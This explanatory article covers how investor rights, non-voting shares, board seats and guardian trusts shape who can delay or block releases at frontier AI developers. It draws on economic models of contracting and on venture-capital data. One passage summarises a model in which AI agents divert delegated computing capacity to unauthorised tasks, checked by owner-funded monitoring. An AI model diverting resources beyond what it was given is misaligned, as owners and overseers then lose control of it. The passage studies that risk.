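# Investor control rights and safety vetoes in the financing of frontier AI developers

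## Who is paid, who votes and who decides on safety

Investor control rights are the powers over a company's decisions that investors get in return for their money, such as votes, board seats or the right to veto particular actions. In most industries, these rights matter mainly to the investors and founders who negotiate them. They matter more widely at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of these companies believe their own products could do great harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its 2026 share sale. Someone at such a company needs the authority to hold back a model, and the company's financing terms help determine who has it.

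Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to a passage of its filing that the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company first sold shares to the public that November, at $83 each, to raise a further $81.3 billion. By then Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion between them, and none of their stock carries votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

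### Cash-flow rights, control rights and the board

A cash-flow right is a right to a share of a company's profits, sale price or dividends. A control right is a right to make or block decisions, through votes, board seats or contractual consents. In the simplest company, someone who owns 10% of the shares receives 10% of any dividend and casts 10% of the votes. But the law allows a company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, to give one class of shares more votes than another, or no votes at all.

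Founders often use this freedom to keep control while they sell most of the company. Their super-voting stock typically carries ten votes per share, according to the law firm Goodwin in *When Everyone Wants In*. At that rate, founders with 20% of the shares cast about 71% of the votes if all other shares carry one vote each. Among companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These figures come from data by the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

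Even a large majority of the votes does not entitle shareholders to run the company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages a corporation's business and affairs, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware law matters here because Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated there. Shareholders elect directors, and some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A corporate law text on Open Casebook notes that shareholders have no right to direct day-to-day operations, contrary to the popular idea that they "own and run the business".

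Releasing a new AI model is ordinarily a business decision, made by the board and the executives under it. A shareholder who thinks the model is dangerous can complain, sell their shares or support different directors at the next election, but normally cannot call a vote that would force the company to withhold the model. The exception in section 141 allows some other arrangements, because a charter can give some of the board's powers to someone else.

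### The instruments

Common stock is the basic share in a company. Its holders split what remains after creditors and preferred shareholders have been paid, and they usually vote for directors.

Holders of preferred stock are entitled to payment before holders of common stock in a sale or liquidation. The amount they are due first is the liquidation preference, which often equals the price the investor paid. Holders of *participating* preferred stock take the preference and then share in the remainder. Holders of *non-participating* preferred stock must choose between taking the preference and converting to common stock.

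Preferred stock usually comes with protective provisions, which let a class of shareholders veto the company actions they list, but no others. The list commonly includes a sale of the company or the issue of new shares that would rank ahead of the existing ones. Goodwin describes AI financings in which founders have narrowed these vetoes, for example so that investors can block a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. Some founders have also obtained protective provisions on their own common stock, with vetoes over future financings, the hiring and firing of executives and "material changes in company direction". That last phrase might cover a long halt in training, which a list confined to sales and share issues would not.

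An investor may also bargain for a board seat, the right to name a director. Directors vote on matters before the board, but they owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, so an investor's nominee cannot simply serve the investor. Goodwin notes that founders prefer to hold their vetoes as stockholders because fiduciary duties constrain them less in that role. A board observer attends meetings and normally receives the directors' papers, but has no vote. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate backer, secured a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board after the upheaval of November 2023 and later gave it up, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) recount in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. An observer may learn of a planned release early and argue against it, but the directors don't have to agree.

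A convertible note is a debt that its holder can, or must, exchange for shares on agreed terms. A $10 million note that converts at $50 a share becomes 200,000 shares, which are worth $16 million if the share price has risen to $80 by then. Before the exchange, the holder is a creditor and has no shareholder's vote, though the note gains value as the shares do. Some notes carry an ownership cap, which limits the percentage of the company that the investor may hold after converting. Amazon's notes at Anthropic have a cap of 12%.

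A profit share is a contractual claim on profits or revenue, and it sometimes ends once the company has paid a fixed multiple of the original investment. An investor who puts in $10 million under a tenfold cap can receive at most $100 million. OpenAI raised money for its for-profit arm on capped terms like these. A profit share gives the investor no vote unless the contract grants one.

Non-voting stock gives its holders the same economic rights as ordinary stock but no vote in elections. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, its Class N stock has the same rights as its publicly traded Class A stock except in voting and conversion. Class N holders vote only where the law requires. Anthropic has also issued shares that carry votes but no economic rights, one to a trust and one to a company that its founders own.

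The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and with the interests of those the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation should put shareholder returns first when safety and profit conflict, although courts defer to directors' judgment enough to give cautious managers considerable leeway. A public benefit corporation loosens that priority, but its shareholders still choose the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form is weak on its own because it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and a company bent on profit could treat the public benefit as a pretext.

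Some developers have given a guardian body, such as a nonprofit, trust or committee, power over the company to protect its stated mission. Fortune (2026), in an article on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, reports that only three companies have ever installed "mission guardians" able to override investors. That count depends on a narrow definition. McDonnell and Rozenshtein find close parallels in the nonprofit foundations that own and control ordinary businesses in parts of Europe, especially Denmark.

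### A worked example

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 20% of a company and receives convertible preferred stock with a non-participating preference of $100 million. The company has no debts and no other preferred stock. If the company is later sold, the investor takes either its preference or a fifth of the sale price, whichever is larger.

| Sale price | If the investor keeps the preference | If it converts to 20% of the common stock | What it chooses | Left for the other holders |
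|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | $10m | Preference | $0 |
| $300m | $100m | $60m | Preference | $200m |
| $500m | $100m | $100m | Either | $400m |
| $800m | $100m | $160m | Conversion | $640m |

The investor does better by switching from the $100 million preference to its 20% share once the price passes $500 million, because 20% of $500 million is $100 million. The original deal also valued the whole company at $500 million, since $100 million bought a fifth of it. Between $100 million and $500 million, the investor receives $100 million whatever the buyer pays, and every extra dollar goes to the holders of common stock. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether to accept a low offer. If the stock had been participating, the investor would have taken $140 million at the $300 million price (the preference plus a fifth of the other $200 million) and $240 million at the $800 million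 price.

None of these figures determines how many votes the investor has. Preferred stock often votes as if it had already been converted to common stock. On that basis, with one vote per share, the investor casts 20% of the votes whatever the sale price, even though it would collect a third of the money in a $300 million sale and two-thirds in a $150 million one. If the contract made the stock non-voting, the payoffs in the table would be the same, but the investor would have no votes. A protective provision covering sales would still let it block the $300 million deal. If the founders had limited that provision to sales returning less than three times the investor's money, the investor could no longer block a sale at $1.5 billion or more, because its 20% would be worth at least $300 million.

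The effect of conversion on control depends on what the investor held before and what it receives. A preferred shareholder that converts into voting common stock has ordinary votes but usually loses its protective provisions, because those belong to the preferred class. A noteholder gains votes if its notes convert into voting stock, but if they convert into non-voting stock, it becomes a shareholder that still cannot vote for directors.

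### Safety decisions and vetoes

A safety decision is a decision to train, pause, restrict, release or withdraw a model based on the harm it might do. If tests show that a new model can help users break into computer networks, the developer might delay it, offer it only to vetted customers, train it further or abandon it. Executives make most of these decisions using authority the board has delegated to them, and the board can overrule them.

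A safety veto is anyone's enforceable power to stop or delay training or release on safety grounds. The veto is direct when the holder's refusal is enough to stop the training or release. For example, a charter clause that forbade the release of a model without a named committee's approval would give that committee a direct veto. A committee that only reviews models and gives advice has no veto. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but a board committee can block a release only to the extent that the board or the charter has given it that power.

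The power to choose directors gives only indirect control over a company's decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board but does not manage daily operations, according to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express. To stop a release by replacing directors, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, remove directors and find replacements willing to act. The new board would then have to meet and order the executives to halt. A company can release a model in less time than that. But the trustees' power extends to any matter the board can decide, whereas a protective provision covers only the actions it lists. Directors who know they can lose their seats may also yield to the trustees without being removed.

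A veto over financing can also slow a developer down, since training costs money. But it is a poor substitute for a safety veto, because the investor can use it for reasons unrelated to harm and it has little force against a company that already has enough cash for training. Anthropic, for example, held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

These are all forms of *formal authority*, the legal right to decide. *Real authority* is effective influence over what is decided, and a party without that legal right can hold it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no vote on the matter, offered to hire him and his colleague Greg Brockman so they could rebuild their work there. Within a week Altman was back at OpenAI.

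### Money at stake and control

Investors and guardians can have a financial stake in a developer, formal control over it, both, or neither. The table sorts four parties by these two criteria, counting control held either directly or through the developer's directors.

| | Formal control | No formal control |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial stake** | The OpenAI Foundation | Amazon at Anthropic |
| **No financial stake** | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | An outside evaluator |

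Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a stake worth about $161 billion at the offer price. The stake was entirely in Class N stock, and Amazon has no vote in the election of directors. It may still have real authority over the company, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and sells part of its output through Amazon's cloud service.

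Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share that elects most of the board and now has no economic rights. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal advisers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the financial claim of the Class T shares at that time as "very small", so the trust has never had a large financial stake in Anthropic's profits. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, both owns part of OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints that company's directors.

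An outside evaluator tests a developer's models and reports on their dangers. Anthropic has agreed to embed such evaluators in the company. An evaluator belongs in the last cell if it owns no shares and its agreement covers access and reporting but gives it no power to stop a release.

The table classifies holders rather than individual shares, because one holder can own shares with different rights. Anthropic's seven founders cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share, which has no economic rights. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. The founders therefore belong with the OpenAI Foundation, among holders with both a large financial stake and a say in how the company is run, although the Class F share alone would suggest grouping them with the trust.

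## What economic models predict when investors have money at stake but no votes

An investor without votes still has preferences about what a company does, and usually has money to pursue them. Since the 1980s economists have modeled how founders and investors divide money and control, mostly with small start-ups in mind. These models start from the fact that no financing contract can cover every future situation. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a 1980 contract between a computer maker and a software firm, which would have needed a clause about the rise of the internet to cover everything. Economists call such contracts *incomplete*. Because the parties cannot list the right decisions in advance, they agree on who will make them, partly through their choice of shares, debt and votes.

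Safety decisions raise the same problem, because an investor and a developer signing an agreement in 2021 could hardly have listed the test results that should delay a model in 2026.

### Control that depends on how the company is doing

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) presents the best-known model of this kind. An entrepreneur who has an idea but no money gets a wealthy investor to cover the cost of a project. The project yields cash, V, which they share, and a private benefit, B, which goes only to the entrepreneur, such as satisfaction in the work, a better reputation, or the power to give jobs to friends. Once the project is under way, both parties learn what state the company is in, and whoever has control chooses what to do. The investor wants to maximize V, while an entrepreneur with a share θ of the cash wants to maximize B + θV.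 Neither aims to maximize B + V, their combined payoff.

Hart illustrates the conflict with a decision about whether to close a project. The entrepreneur owns 10% of the cash flows and gets a private benefit worth $100 from continuing, while closing would save $200. Closing is better for the entrepreneur and investor combined, but the entrepreneur would receive only $20 of the saving and so continues. An investor in control would close the project. If closing saved only $80, continuing would be better for the two combined, but an investor in control would still close the project.

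Aghion and Bolton conclude that control should depend on the state of the company. The investor should have control when pursuing cash would destroy little of the entrepreneur's private benefit, and the entrepreneur should have it when the loss would be large. Goldstein's lecture notes on the model, *Financial Contracting*, treat the decision as whether to expand. The entrepreneur always wants to expand, the investor never does, and expansion is worthwhile only in good times. The company therefore makes the right choice if the investor decides in bad times and the entrepreneur decides in good times. Investor control in bad times also raises the investor's expected return, so the entrepreneur can finance projects that would otherwise find no backer. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, since creditors gain power over a company when it defaults.

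The model also explains why some investors accept no votes. If a project is sure to return the investor's money whatever the entrepreneur decides, the investor can take a safe claim and give up all control. Votes are valuable to investors when a bad decision could prevent them from recovering their money. Hart uses this reasoning to explain why venture capitalists hold fewer control rights in later financing rounds, when a company needs less cash relative to its expected profits. The implication for a frontier AI developer is unclear, because it may expect enormous profits but also needs far more cash than a start-up does.

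Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main finding about contingent control holds only under an additional condition. Vauhkonen (2003), in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, extended the model to fit a pattern seen in venture capital, in which investors take full control after poor results and give up most of their control after very good ones. The original model does not require that pattern, because a founder might be the wrong person to run a very successful company, and investors would then need control in good times. Hart suggests that contracts rarely give investors control in this way because founders would have little reason to work hard for success if it meant losing their jobs.

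The triggers in these models are also financial, such as low earnings or a missed payment, because a court must be able to verify them. A trigger based on danger would be harder to write. If the most capable AI systems are both the most profitable and the most dangerous, tying control to financial performance would leave the founder in charge when the danger is greatest. Whether that is good depends on how much the founder cares about harm to others and whether investors can change the founder's mind.

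### A worked example: release or delay

The following example is the author's own and its numbers are purely illustrative. It puts a safety decision into Aghion and Bolton's framework.

A company has finished training a model. It will earn 100 if it releases the model now and 70 if it delays for more safety work. Investors receive 60% of the earnings and have no votes. The founder receives the other 40% and has all the votes. Releasing now harms outsiders by 10 in a low-risk state and 60 in a high-risk state, while delaying harms no one. Everyone knows which state it is before the founder decides. Investors care only about money. The founder counts each unit of harm as a personal loss of *w* units, where *w* lies between 0 and 1.

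If everyone's gains and losses count equally, release is better in the low-risk state (90 against 70) and delay is better in the high-risk state (70 against 40).

Release brings the founder 12 more in cash than delay, because 40% of 100 is 40 and 40% of 70 is 28. In the low-risk state the founder always releases, since the harm lowers the founder's payoff by at most 10. In the high-risk state the harm lowers it by 60*w*, which exceeds 12 once the weight *w* is above 0.2. A founder with a weight of 0.4 loses 24 from the harm and gains 12 in cash, and so prefers delay by 12. Founder control seems to produce the right decision in both states.

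But the investors gain 18 from release, since they receive 60 rather than 42. They can offer the founder between 12 and 18 to release the model. If they pay 15, the company releases it and each side is 3 better off. Instead of paying cash, investors could give the founder extra stock or pay a higher price for new shares in the next financing round, which would dilute the founder less.

At a weight of 0.6, the founder counts the harm as a loss of 36, for a net loss of 24. The investors will pay at most 18, so no deal is possible and the delay stands.

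| Founder's weight on harm | Founder's net result from release in the high-risk state | Most the investors would pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +6 | 18 | Release, with no payment needed |
| 0.4 | −12 | 18 | Release, after a payment |
| 0.5 | −18 | 18 | Either |
| 0.6 | −24 | 18 | Delay |

In general, investors can buy a release if the founder's net loss is smaller than their own gain:

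60*w* − 12 < 18, so 60*w* < 30, so *w* < 0.5.

Release earns the whole company an extra 30 and causes harm of 60. The threshold for a deal is the extra earnings divided by the harm, or 0.5, however the two sides split the earnings. A founder with only 10% of the earnings would begin to prefer delay at a weight of 0.05 rather than 0.2, but the investors would then have 27 to offer, so the threshold for a deal would still be 0.5. Selling more non-voting stock therefore makes the founder more cautious before bargaining but doesn't change the outcome of the bargaining. A larger commercial prize raises the threshold. If release earned 115, the extra earnings would be 45, and only a founder with a weight above 0.75 would refuse the investors' offer.

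Hart discusses payments of this kind in a footnote. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely will reach the outcome that is best for them jointly, whoever has formal control. At a weight of 0.4, the founder and investors together gain 6 from release, because it adds 30 in earnings and the founder values the harm at 24. Release is efficient in the sense these models use, which counts only the contracting parties. The people who suffer the harm of 60 take no part in the bargaining, and the founder's concern accounts for only 24 of it. Renegotiation can therefore lead to release even when the founder has control and sincerely dislikes the harm, and nobody breaks a contract.

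The votes still matter, because founders are usually short of cash. As Hart notes, an investor can pay a founder to give way more easily than a founder can pay an investor. Suppose the investors had the votes and 80% of the earnings, and the founder had 20% and a weight of 0.6. Release would leave the founder 30 worse off overall and the investors 24 better off. The founder would want to pay the investors to delay, but after a delay the founder's whole share would be worth only 14, less than the 24 the investors would give up, so the company would release the model. If the founder had the votes instead, the investors' gain of 24 could not cover the founder's loss of 30, and the company would delay the release.

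Investors will also consider the founder's likely caution before they invest. If they put in 40, they profit even when the founder delays, because their share is then worth 42. If they put in 50 and expect a founder with a weight of 0.6 to delay in the high-risk state, they expect to lose money unless the chance of that state is about 56% or less. A founder known to be very cautious may therefore have to accept worse terms, or give up some votes, to raise the same amount.

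Investors may also threaten not to fund the next round if the founder delays release. Without that funding, the company may earn much less than 70. A founder with a weight of 0.4 values release at 16, which is 40 in cash less 24 for the harm. If the refusal cut the earnings from delay below 40, the founder's share would fall below 16 and the founder would release without any payment. The investors would lose money by carrying out the threat, so the founder might not believe it. The threat would also matter less to a founder with ample cash.

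Payments are harder to arrange when there are many investors, since each would rather let the others pay. They may also fail to sway a guardian body whose members have no share of the profits and are not allowed to accept gifts. If no payment is possible, the 0.5 threshold no longer applies, and a guardian who puts any weight on harm will choose delay in the high-risk state. Investors might still offer something the guardian values, such as more money for safety research, and a trustee could accept that in good faith.

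### How the type of claim shapes what investors want

The example treats all investors as alike, but debtholders and stockholders can want different things from the same company. *A Theory of Debt and Equity* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1994) showed how the returns on a security affect its holder's wish to intervene.

In their model, a manager first chooses how hard to work, which investors cannot see. The company then earns a profit, and investors also receive a signal about its prospects that they could not have written into a contract. Next, whoever controls the company decides whether to stop or continue. Stopping is financially safer, while continuing can bring larger gains or larger losses. In Goldstein's summary, debt holders lean toward stopping and equity holders toward continuing.

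Suppose a company owes its creditors 50. Stopping would raise exactly 50, and continuing would bring in 120 or nothing, with equal chances. Continuing is worth 60 on average, so the company as a whole should continue. The creditors would still prefer to stop, because they get 50 if the company stops and 25 on average if it continues. The shareholders would prefer to continue, because they get nothing if it stops and 35 on average if it continues, since a success leaves them 70 after repaying the debt.

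Dewatripont and Tirole think this disagreement can be useful. A manager works harder if low profits make investors more likely to stop the project, even when continuing would be better. A single owner of all the debt and equity would not carry out that threat, since by then the owner would choose whatever was worth more. Creditors will, because their claim makes stopping attractive. The best arrangement gives control to creditors after low profits and to shareholders after high profits. A company can create this arrangement by owing the right amount of short-term debt.

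Hart shows the same pressure in a simple model of a company that costs 56 to set up. Its manager wants to keep cash in reserve against a future calamity, and investors must spend 18 to intervene and take the cash out. With a single controlling shareholder, the manager keeps 40 of the company's first 50 in earnings. The company is then worth only 52.25 to investors, so they will not finance it. If the company instead owes a short-term creditor 20, the manager pays the debt in full, the reserve falls to 30 and the company is worth exactly 56. However, its chance of surviving the calamity falls from 65% to 60%. This matters for safety because a cash reserve also allows a developer to wait. Debt that forces a company to pay out its reserve makes a long delay harder to fund, even if the creditor has no opinion about the developer's AI model.

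Applied to the instruments that AI developers use, the theory suggests that holders of non-voting stock will generally favour a risky release with a large commercial upside, just as voting shareholders would. The holder of a capped profit share should behave more like a shareholder when payouts are well below the cap, but grow more cautious as they approach it, because growth beyond that point brings the holder nothing. The holder of a convertible note has a creditor's protection if the company does badly and a shareholder's gains if it does well.

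These results do not imply that creditors would protect AI safety. In the economic model, stopping is safe because it makes the company's returns more certain. Delaying an AI model might instead use up cash and lose customers, in which case creditors could be the investors who press hardest for release.

*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) considers an investor who funds a project in stages and can abandon it between them. The entrepreneur is tempted to make short-term results look better than they are to keep the funding coming. With a convertible security, better-looking results also make the investor more likely to convert and take a larger share of the profits, so the entrepreneur gains less from exaggerating them. A developer that rushed out an impressive AI model just before a financing round would face a similar trade-off. But the investor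 in the paper wants accurate information about profits, and a convertible security does nothing to stop a founder from concealing a danger that doesn't affect profits.

Hellmann (2006), in *IPOs, Acquisitions, and the Use of Convertible Securities in Venture Capital*, asks why venture investors' preferred stock usually converts automatically when a company goes public. In the model, both the entrepreneur and the investor add value through effort. The best contract gives the investor a larger share of the cash if the start-up is acquired than if it goes public. Convertible preferred stock does this because the investor can keep its preference in an acquisition but must take common stock in a public offering. Hellmann also finds that control rights should depend on circumstances if the company is to choose the right kind of exit.

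Cornelli and Yosha study how conversion changes the division of profits. In Hellmann's model the investor converts at the moment of success, but in Vauhkonen's extension of Aghion and Bolton, investors give up most of their control after very good results. Neither of the two papers on conversion supports a general rule that it gives investors control. Whether conversion brings votes at a real developer depends on the terms the developer agreed to.

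### Authority without information, and monitors without a stake

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, studied a different way in which the legal right to decide can fail. In their model a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The principal could be a board of directors and the agent the company's management. With some effort the principal learns everything about the projects with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which earns her B. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent recommends, because the agent's favourite is still worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. If nobody is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

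EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her own investigation.

Executives have real authority over a release when they understand it and the board does not. Suppose the board fully understands 20% of proposed releases and the executives understand 90%. The board makes the choice itself in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), it approves what the executives propose, even though it has the right to refuse.

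In this model, the agent puts less effort into investigating projects when the board is better informed. His favourite project is worth b to him, but he gets to choose it only when the principal is uninformed, so his reward for investigating is proportional to (1 − E)b. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent gains real authority when his superior is overloaded with decisions, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. A board or trust that supervises a frontier developer part-time, with competitors about to launch their own models, could easily meet the first two conditions. Aghion and Tirole also show that when interests differ sharply, an agent may tell a principal less because she can overrule him. A strong safety veto might therefore make executives less open about worrying test results unless it came with a right to see those results.

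In the model, it makes sense for the principal to approve a proposal it doesn't understand because the agent's choice is good for the principal on average. A guardian who thinks the average proposed release does more harm than good should refuse when uninformed, which would give executives a reason to produce convincing evidence. So the prediction that a guardian will approve whatever executives propose depends on how dangerous the guardian expects a typical release to be.

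Real authority here comes from information, whereas investors in the release example got their way with money. A non-voting investor that also supplies a developer's computing power may have both information and money.

Aghion and Tirole take the cost of becoming informed as given. Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, ask what makes anyone willing to bear it. Their paper is about banks and other intermediaries, which watch over companies on behalf of less informed investors. A borrower can run a project well or choose a worse version that brings a private benefit. Monitoring reduces that temptation, but other investors cannot see whether the monitor has done the work. The monitor must therefore own enough of the project to find the work worthwhile. If monitoring costs *c* and raises the chance of success from p<sub>L</sub> to p<sub>H</sub>,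 the monitor's reward from success, R, must satisfy

(p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>)R ≥ *c*.

For example, if monitoring costs 2 and raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%, the monitor must receive at least 10 when the project succeeds.

By this reasoning, a guardian body with no financial stake has no financial reason to study an AI model closely. Trustees might do so from conviction or to protect their reputations, but the economic model leaves out such motives. Giving them shares would not solve the problem, because they would then look mainly for threats to the company's commercial success. A safety monitor would have the right incentive only if its pay or standing depended on harm avoided, which is much harder to measure than profit. Large non-voting investors have a strong financial reason to watch the company but no formal power to act on what they find.

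### When investors would want caution themselves

So far the investors have wanted release because it earns more. They would prefer delay if they bore enough of the harm as a financial loss.

Legal liability is the most direct way to bring this about. Suppose the company in the release example has to compensate victims for a quarter of the harm. In the high-risk state it pays 15, so release earns 85, only 15 more than delay. The uncompensated harm is 45, and if the founder cares only about that part, the threshold falls from one half to one third (15 divided by 45). If the company has to pay for more than half of the harm, release earns less than 70 and the investors themselves want to wait.

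Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A 6% chance of causing 1,000 in harm has the same expected cost of 60. But if the company has nothing except the 100 it earns from release, it can lose at most that 100, so release is still worth 94 on average to its shareholders (94% of 100). They would choose release over 70 even under a law that made the company fully liable.

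Customers' losses can also affect a developer's investors, though less directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on making its AI safer. It then negotiates a fee with each customer, and the customers choose their own safety spending and compete for sales. In the basic version, only the customers pay when the AI makes a mistake, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because customers will pay more for an AI that causes them fewer losses.

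Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a customer that cuts its losses from errors can also take sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, since its fees capture only part of the benefit. Minimum safety standards raise spending in the model, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers frequent, less serious errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore supports the view that commercial pressure improves everyday reliability, but investors can learn little from it about a model that might cause a disaster.

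*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each developer gains from finishing sooner but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend that period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

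An investor with equal stakes in all three companies would not care which of them won the prize, and would bear the danger that each created for the others. The common rule in Gan's model describes what that investor would choose, though Gan does not discuss diversified investors. The same investor could achieve much less through a single company, because when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. An investor in just one developer has even less reason to ask for restraint, since it would bear the cost of the delay while a competitor took the prize.

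Diversification outside the AI industry can also affect whether an investor prefers release. Suppose an investment fund owns 5% of the developer in the release example and 5% of every other company. Release in the high-risk state earns the fund 1.5, which is 5% of the extra 30. If more than half of the harm of 60 falls on companies in its portfolio, the fund loses more than 1.5 and prefers delay. This threshold is the same for any fund that owns an equal fraction of every company. An investor with 60% of the developer gains 18 from release, so it prefers delay only if it bears more than 30% of the total harm through its other holdings. Neither investor loses money from harm to people that leaves company profits unchanged.

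A small diversified investor also knows that its own choices barely affect the overall risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models the consequences. Companies delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely the whole economy is to lose part of its output. Investors account for this risk when they value AI capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed. Under the basic model's conditions, they build too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

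That result can reverse when the economy has two industries. In one of Pinter's examples, more AI capacity in one industry raises the price of the other industry's output. Agents in that other industry then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion falls. Whether investors put too much or too little money into AI capacity therefore depends on how the industries are connected.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks on their AI agents. If every company spends more on checking and keeps the same AI capacity, people are not necessarily better off, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. A small, coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can make people better off. No single investor has enough reason to start that shift, because each would pay for its own part while everyone benefited from the lower risk.

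## How venture contracts divide money and control

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies and hope to sell them at a profit years later. Their contracts show how investors and founders actually divide the rights described in economic models. Because the contracts are private, researchers have gathered them from investors, official filings and founders willing to share their records. The samples mostly cover small start-ups financed between the late 1980s and 2017. In these companies, investors tended to gain control as they put in more money, and they gave up much of that control if the company went public.

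### Separate bargains over money, votes and board seats

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied contracts that 14 venture capital firms provided for 213 investments they had made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The median commitment per round was $4.5 million, and 204 of the 213 rounds used convertible preferred stock.

After a typical round, venture investors owned about half of the equity, founders about 30%, and employees and others the remaining 20%. Votes and board seats were divided differently. Some founders could earn more voting shares by meeting targets or staying with the company, and some contracts gave investors more board seats if the company did badly. The table therefore shows control in both good and bad outcomes.

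| Share of rounds in which each side has a majority | Investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, if the founders meet every condition | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Votes, if the founders meet none | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Board seats, in normal times | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Board seats, if the company does badly | 36% | 12% | 52% |

Investors had a majority of the votes about twice as often as they had a majority of the board, because the two sides agreed in advance who would fill each seat, whatever the shareholder vote. They usually left one or more seats for outsiders acceptable to both. An investor group could therefore own half of a company and win most shareholder votes, yet still need an outsider's support to dismiss the chief executive.

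Investors were much more consistent about protecting their money. They ranked ahead of the founders in a liquidation in all but one round, and in 98% of rounds their claim was at least as large as their investment. In 79% of rounds, they could also demand that the company buy back their shares, typically after five years.

### Control that depends on results

Nearly three-quarters of the rounds made at least one right depend on a later event. In 18% of all rounds, and 25% of first rounds, control of a majority of the votes could shift depending on how the company or its managers performed. One contract gave investors voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure. Another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth dropped too low, and a third gave them a board majority if the company failed to hire a chief executive within nine months. Kaplan and Stromberg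 found that investors generally took full control after poor results and gave up most of it after very good ones, broadly as Aghion and Bolton's model predicts.

About 9% of the rounds made a right depend on non-financial performance, such as regulatory approval of a new drug, the completion of clinical tests or the release of a new version of a product. A clause tied to an AI safety evaluation would therefore have some precedent.

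The precedent is limited, however. The non-financial triggers released money or shares, along with the shares' votes, but none changed control of the board. Board control usually changed when the company failed to pay a dividend or buy back the investors' shares, a trigger that appeared in 19% of rounds. The non-financial clauses that Kaplan and Stromberg describe also rewarded progress, and none paid a founder to hold a product back.

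Someone must also judge whether a condition has been met. Contracts more often included conditions based on non-financial results or particular actions when investors already had control. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that investors may accept such vague conditions only when they do the judging. A safety trigger would have the same weakness if the party that wanted to release the model also decided whether it had passed the test.

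### From the first round to a public listing

Investors usually gain control of the board gradually, over several financing rounds. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, they had a secure board majority in 27% of second rounds, 35% of third rounds and 55% of later ones. Each new investment also diluted the founders' equity.

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced this shift in a much larger sample of 7,780 start-ups between 2002 and 2017. They combined securities filings with a commercial database and classified many directors by hand. This changed their classification of who controlled the board in 49% of company-years, mainly because the database lacked many executives who were directors.

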